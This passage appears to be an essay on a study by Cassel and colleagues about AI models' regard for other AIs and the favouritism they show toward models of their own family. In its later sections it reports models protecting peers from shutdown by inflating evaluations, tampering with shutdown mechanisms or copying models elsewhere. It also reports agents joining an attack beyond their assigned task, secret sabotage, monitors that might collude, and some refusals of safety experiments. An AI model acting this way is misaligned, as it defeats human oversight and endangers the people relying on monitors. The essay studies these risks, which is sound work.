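| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | offered peers practical help |
| Grok 4.3 | 4 | gave up its own jobs for a coworker |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | none of these, though it came second to Grok in giving up jobs |

The models also differed greatly in the kind of concern they showed, which the ranking does not reflect. Grok was the most willing to give up its own jobs but almost never comforted anyone. Claude offered comfort more often than material help, while GPT did the reverse. When acting as a researcher, Claude gave its subjects a way to leave the experiment 29% of the time without being asked to, compared with 18% for GPT and 2% for Gemini.

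The models' roles also mattered. Claude, Gemini and GPT together comforted a subagent in 43% of cases but supported a struggling peer in only 14%. Cassel and colleagues suggest that a manager may feel some responsibility for its subagent that it doesn't feel for a peer. An impartial agent would need some other reason to treat them differently, such as that hostile comments create a greater need for comfort than a failed proof does.

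These percentages measure how often a model helped, not how much weight it gave to others' welfare. A model that gives others little weight will still help often if helping means giving up little. Cassel and colleagues came closer to measuring the weight with an experiment that varied what Claude would give up by helping. They asked Claude to monitor conversations between agents and told it how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it stepped in to stop one agent from abusing another. In the conversations where this number made a difference, Claude always stepped in when it was below 3, and did so less often as it rose towards 200. Someone who gave everyone equal weight would also stop stepping in at some point, since the unreviewed conversations might contain worse abuse. To work out how much weight Claude gave to others' welfare, we would need to know how much good it expected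 from each review.

### Favouring one's own kind

Some of Cassel and colleagues' findings could fit Sidgwick's principle, which allows for uncertainty about another's good. As a researcher, Claude voiced more concern for larger models, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between concern and size (1 would mean that concern rose with every increase in size). It said that lying to a very small model "isn't a meaningful ethical issue". If Claude thought that a small model had a 1% chance of being able to suffer and a large one a 20% chance, the same treatment would do 20 times as much expected harm to the large one, so giving equal weight to each model's good would require more concern for the large one.

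The effect of family membership is harder to justify. Claude and Gemini showed more regard for models from their own family than for others, while Grok treated other Groks worse. In tests of Claude, Cassel and colleagues varied the other agent's label separately from the actual model, and only the label had a clear effect. When two agents needed the same resources, Claude gave them 51% of the time to GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time to Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5.

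One possible defence is that a model has better grounds for trusting another that reasons as it does. Cassel and colleagues mention correlated reasoning as a possible justification, and cite a 2026 study, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, which found that models cooperate more with models they believe are similar to themselves. Superrational players would do the same. But the defence applies better to cooperation between agents who can help each other than to gifts. It also makes the giver's regard for the recipient depend on what the giver can expect in return, so that regard would not be concern for the recipient's own sake.

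### Behaviour and motive

Cassel and colleagues say that they measured only apparent regard. A model that shares resources may see sharing as a step towards a larger goal. One that protects experimental subjects may be avoiding anything that resembles harm, whether or not it believes anyone could be harmed. A model may also be following human manners, or showing other AIs the helpfulness its developers trained it to show people. Or it may regard itself and the other agent as parts of one larger self, which would make its help closer to prudence than benevolence.

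A model's own explanations don't settle the question. Claude cited efficiency in 76% of sessions when it gave resources to a peer labelled Claude in the experiment with the swapped labels. When the peer had a different label and Claude kept the resources, it cited the need to focus on its own task in 87% of sessions. The situations were otherwise identical, so the label made the difference, but neither explanation mentioned it.

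Batson's experiments on human empathy suggest a better approach, which is to change a condition that would affect helping under one motive but not another. If models help because they expect someone to judge them, they should help less when they think nobody is watching. In fewer than 1% of transcripts, Cassel and colleagues found explicit signs that a model suspected a test, but a model can suspect one without mentioning it. They suggest that such experiments, or methods for examining a model's internal workings, might distinguish real regard from apparent regard, but they didn't use either for that purpose.

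Other studies they review show that the results depend heavily on the situation. *CoopEval* (2026) found that current leading models defect in social dilemmas unless they have a mechanism such as contracts. In a simulation with scarce resources, Claude models mostly shared with other agents, while GPT-4o attacked them in 83% of trials. Any one of these experiments, taken alone, could easily give the impression that language models in general are generous or ruthless.

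### Whether regard between AI systems is safe

One way to make powerful AI safer is to have one model check another's work, but this fails if the two cooperate against the people relying on it. A monitor that cares about the model it is watching may be reluctant to report it, especially if it regards surveillance, modification and shutdown as harms. Cassel and colleagues cite *Peer Preservation* (2026), in which all eight leading models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown by inflating its evaluations, tampering with the shutdown mechanism or copying the model elsewhere.

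In 2026, about 700 AI agents went outside their assigned task to join an attack involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that the agents joined from "a general inclination to help their peers" and that some risked their own task scores to test techniques for the others. Commentators disagree about the explanation, and self-sacrifice for the group is compatible with all three that they propose. Some think the agents acted from altruism, others that they had in effect committed themselves in advance to cooperating, and others that training in groups had reinforced the habit of cooperating.

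Regard for others can also make AI systems safer. Conflict between agents can escalate and cause harm even when none of them has bad goals, and agents that others treat well may behave more predictably. An AI that considers how its work affects others might object to a harmful experiment that a more obedient one would build. In the tests by Cassel and colleagues, the models objected mostly when refusing would do little harm to safety research. They almost never refused to help with the most valuable safety experiments, and the researchers saw no secret sabotage. A different 2026 study found secret sabotage by Gemini 3.1 Pro after experimenters began the model's response with expressions of concern for another model's welfare.

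Favouritism makes regard more dangerous, because the monitor may come from the same family as the model it checks. Favouritism could also be unfair to people. If a bank's AI gives better terms to agents from its own family, customers who use a different company's AI will pay more for their loans.

Cassel and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown that welfare regard leads current models to collude. If it does, one cause may be that the models care more about other AIs than about people. Suppose shutting down a faulty agent would reduce its welfare, if it has any, by 5 units, and leaving it running would reduce people's welfare by 20. A monitor that gives other agents a weight of 1 and people a weight of 0.2 counts the people's loss as 4, less than the agent's 5, so it protects the agent. If it weighted everyone equally, it would allow the shutdown.
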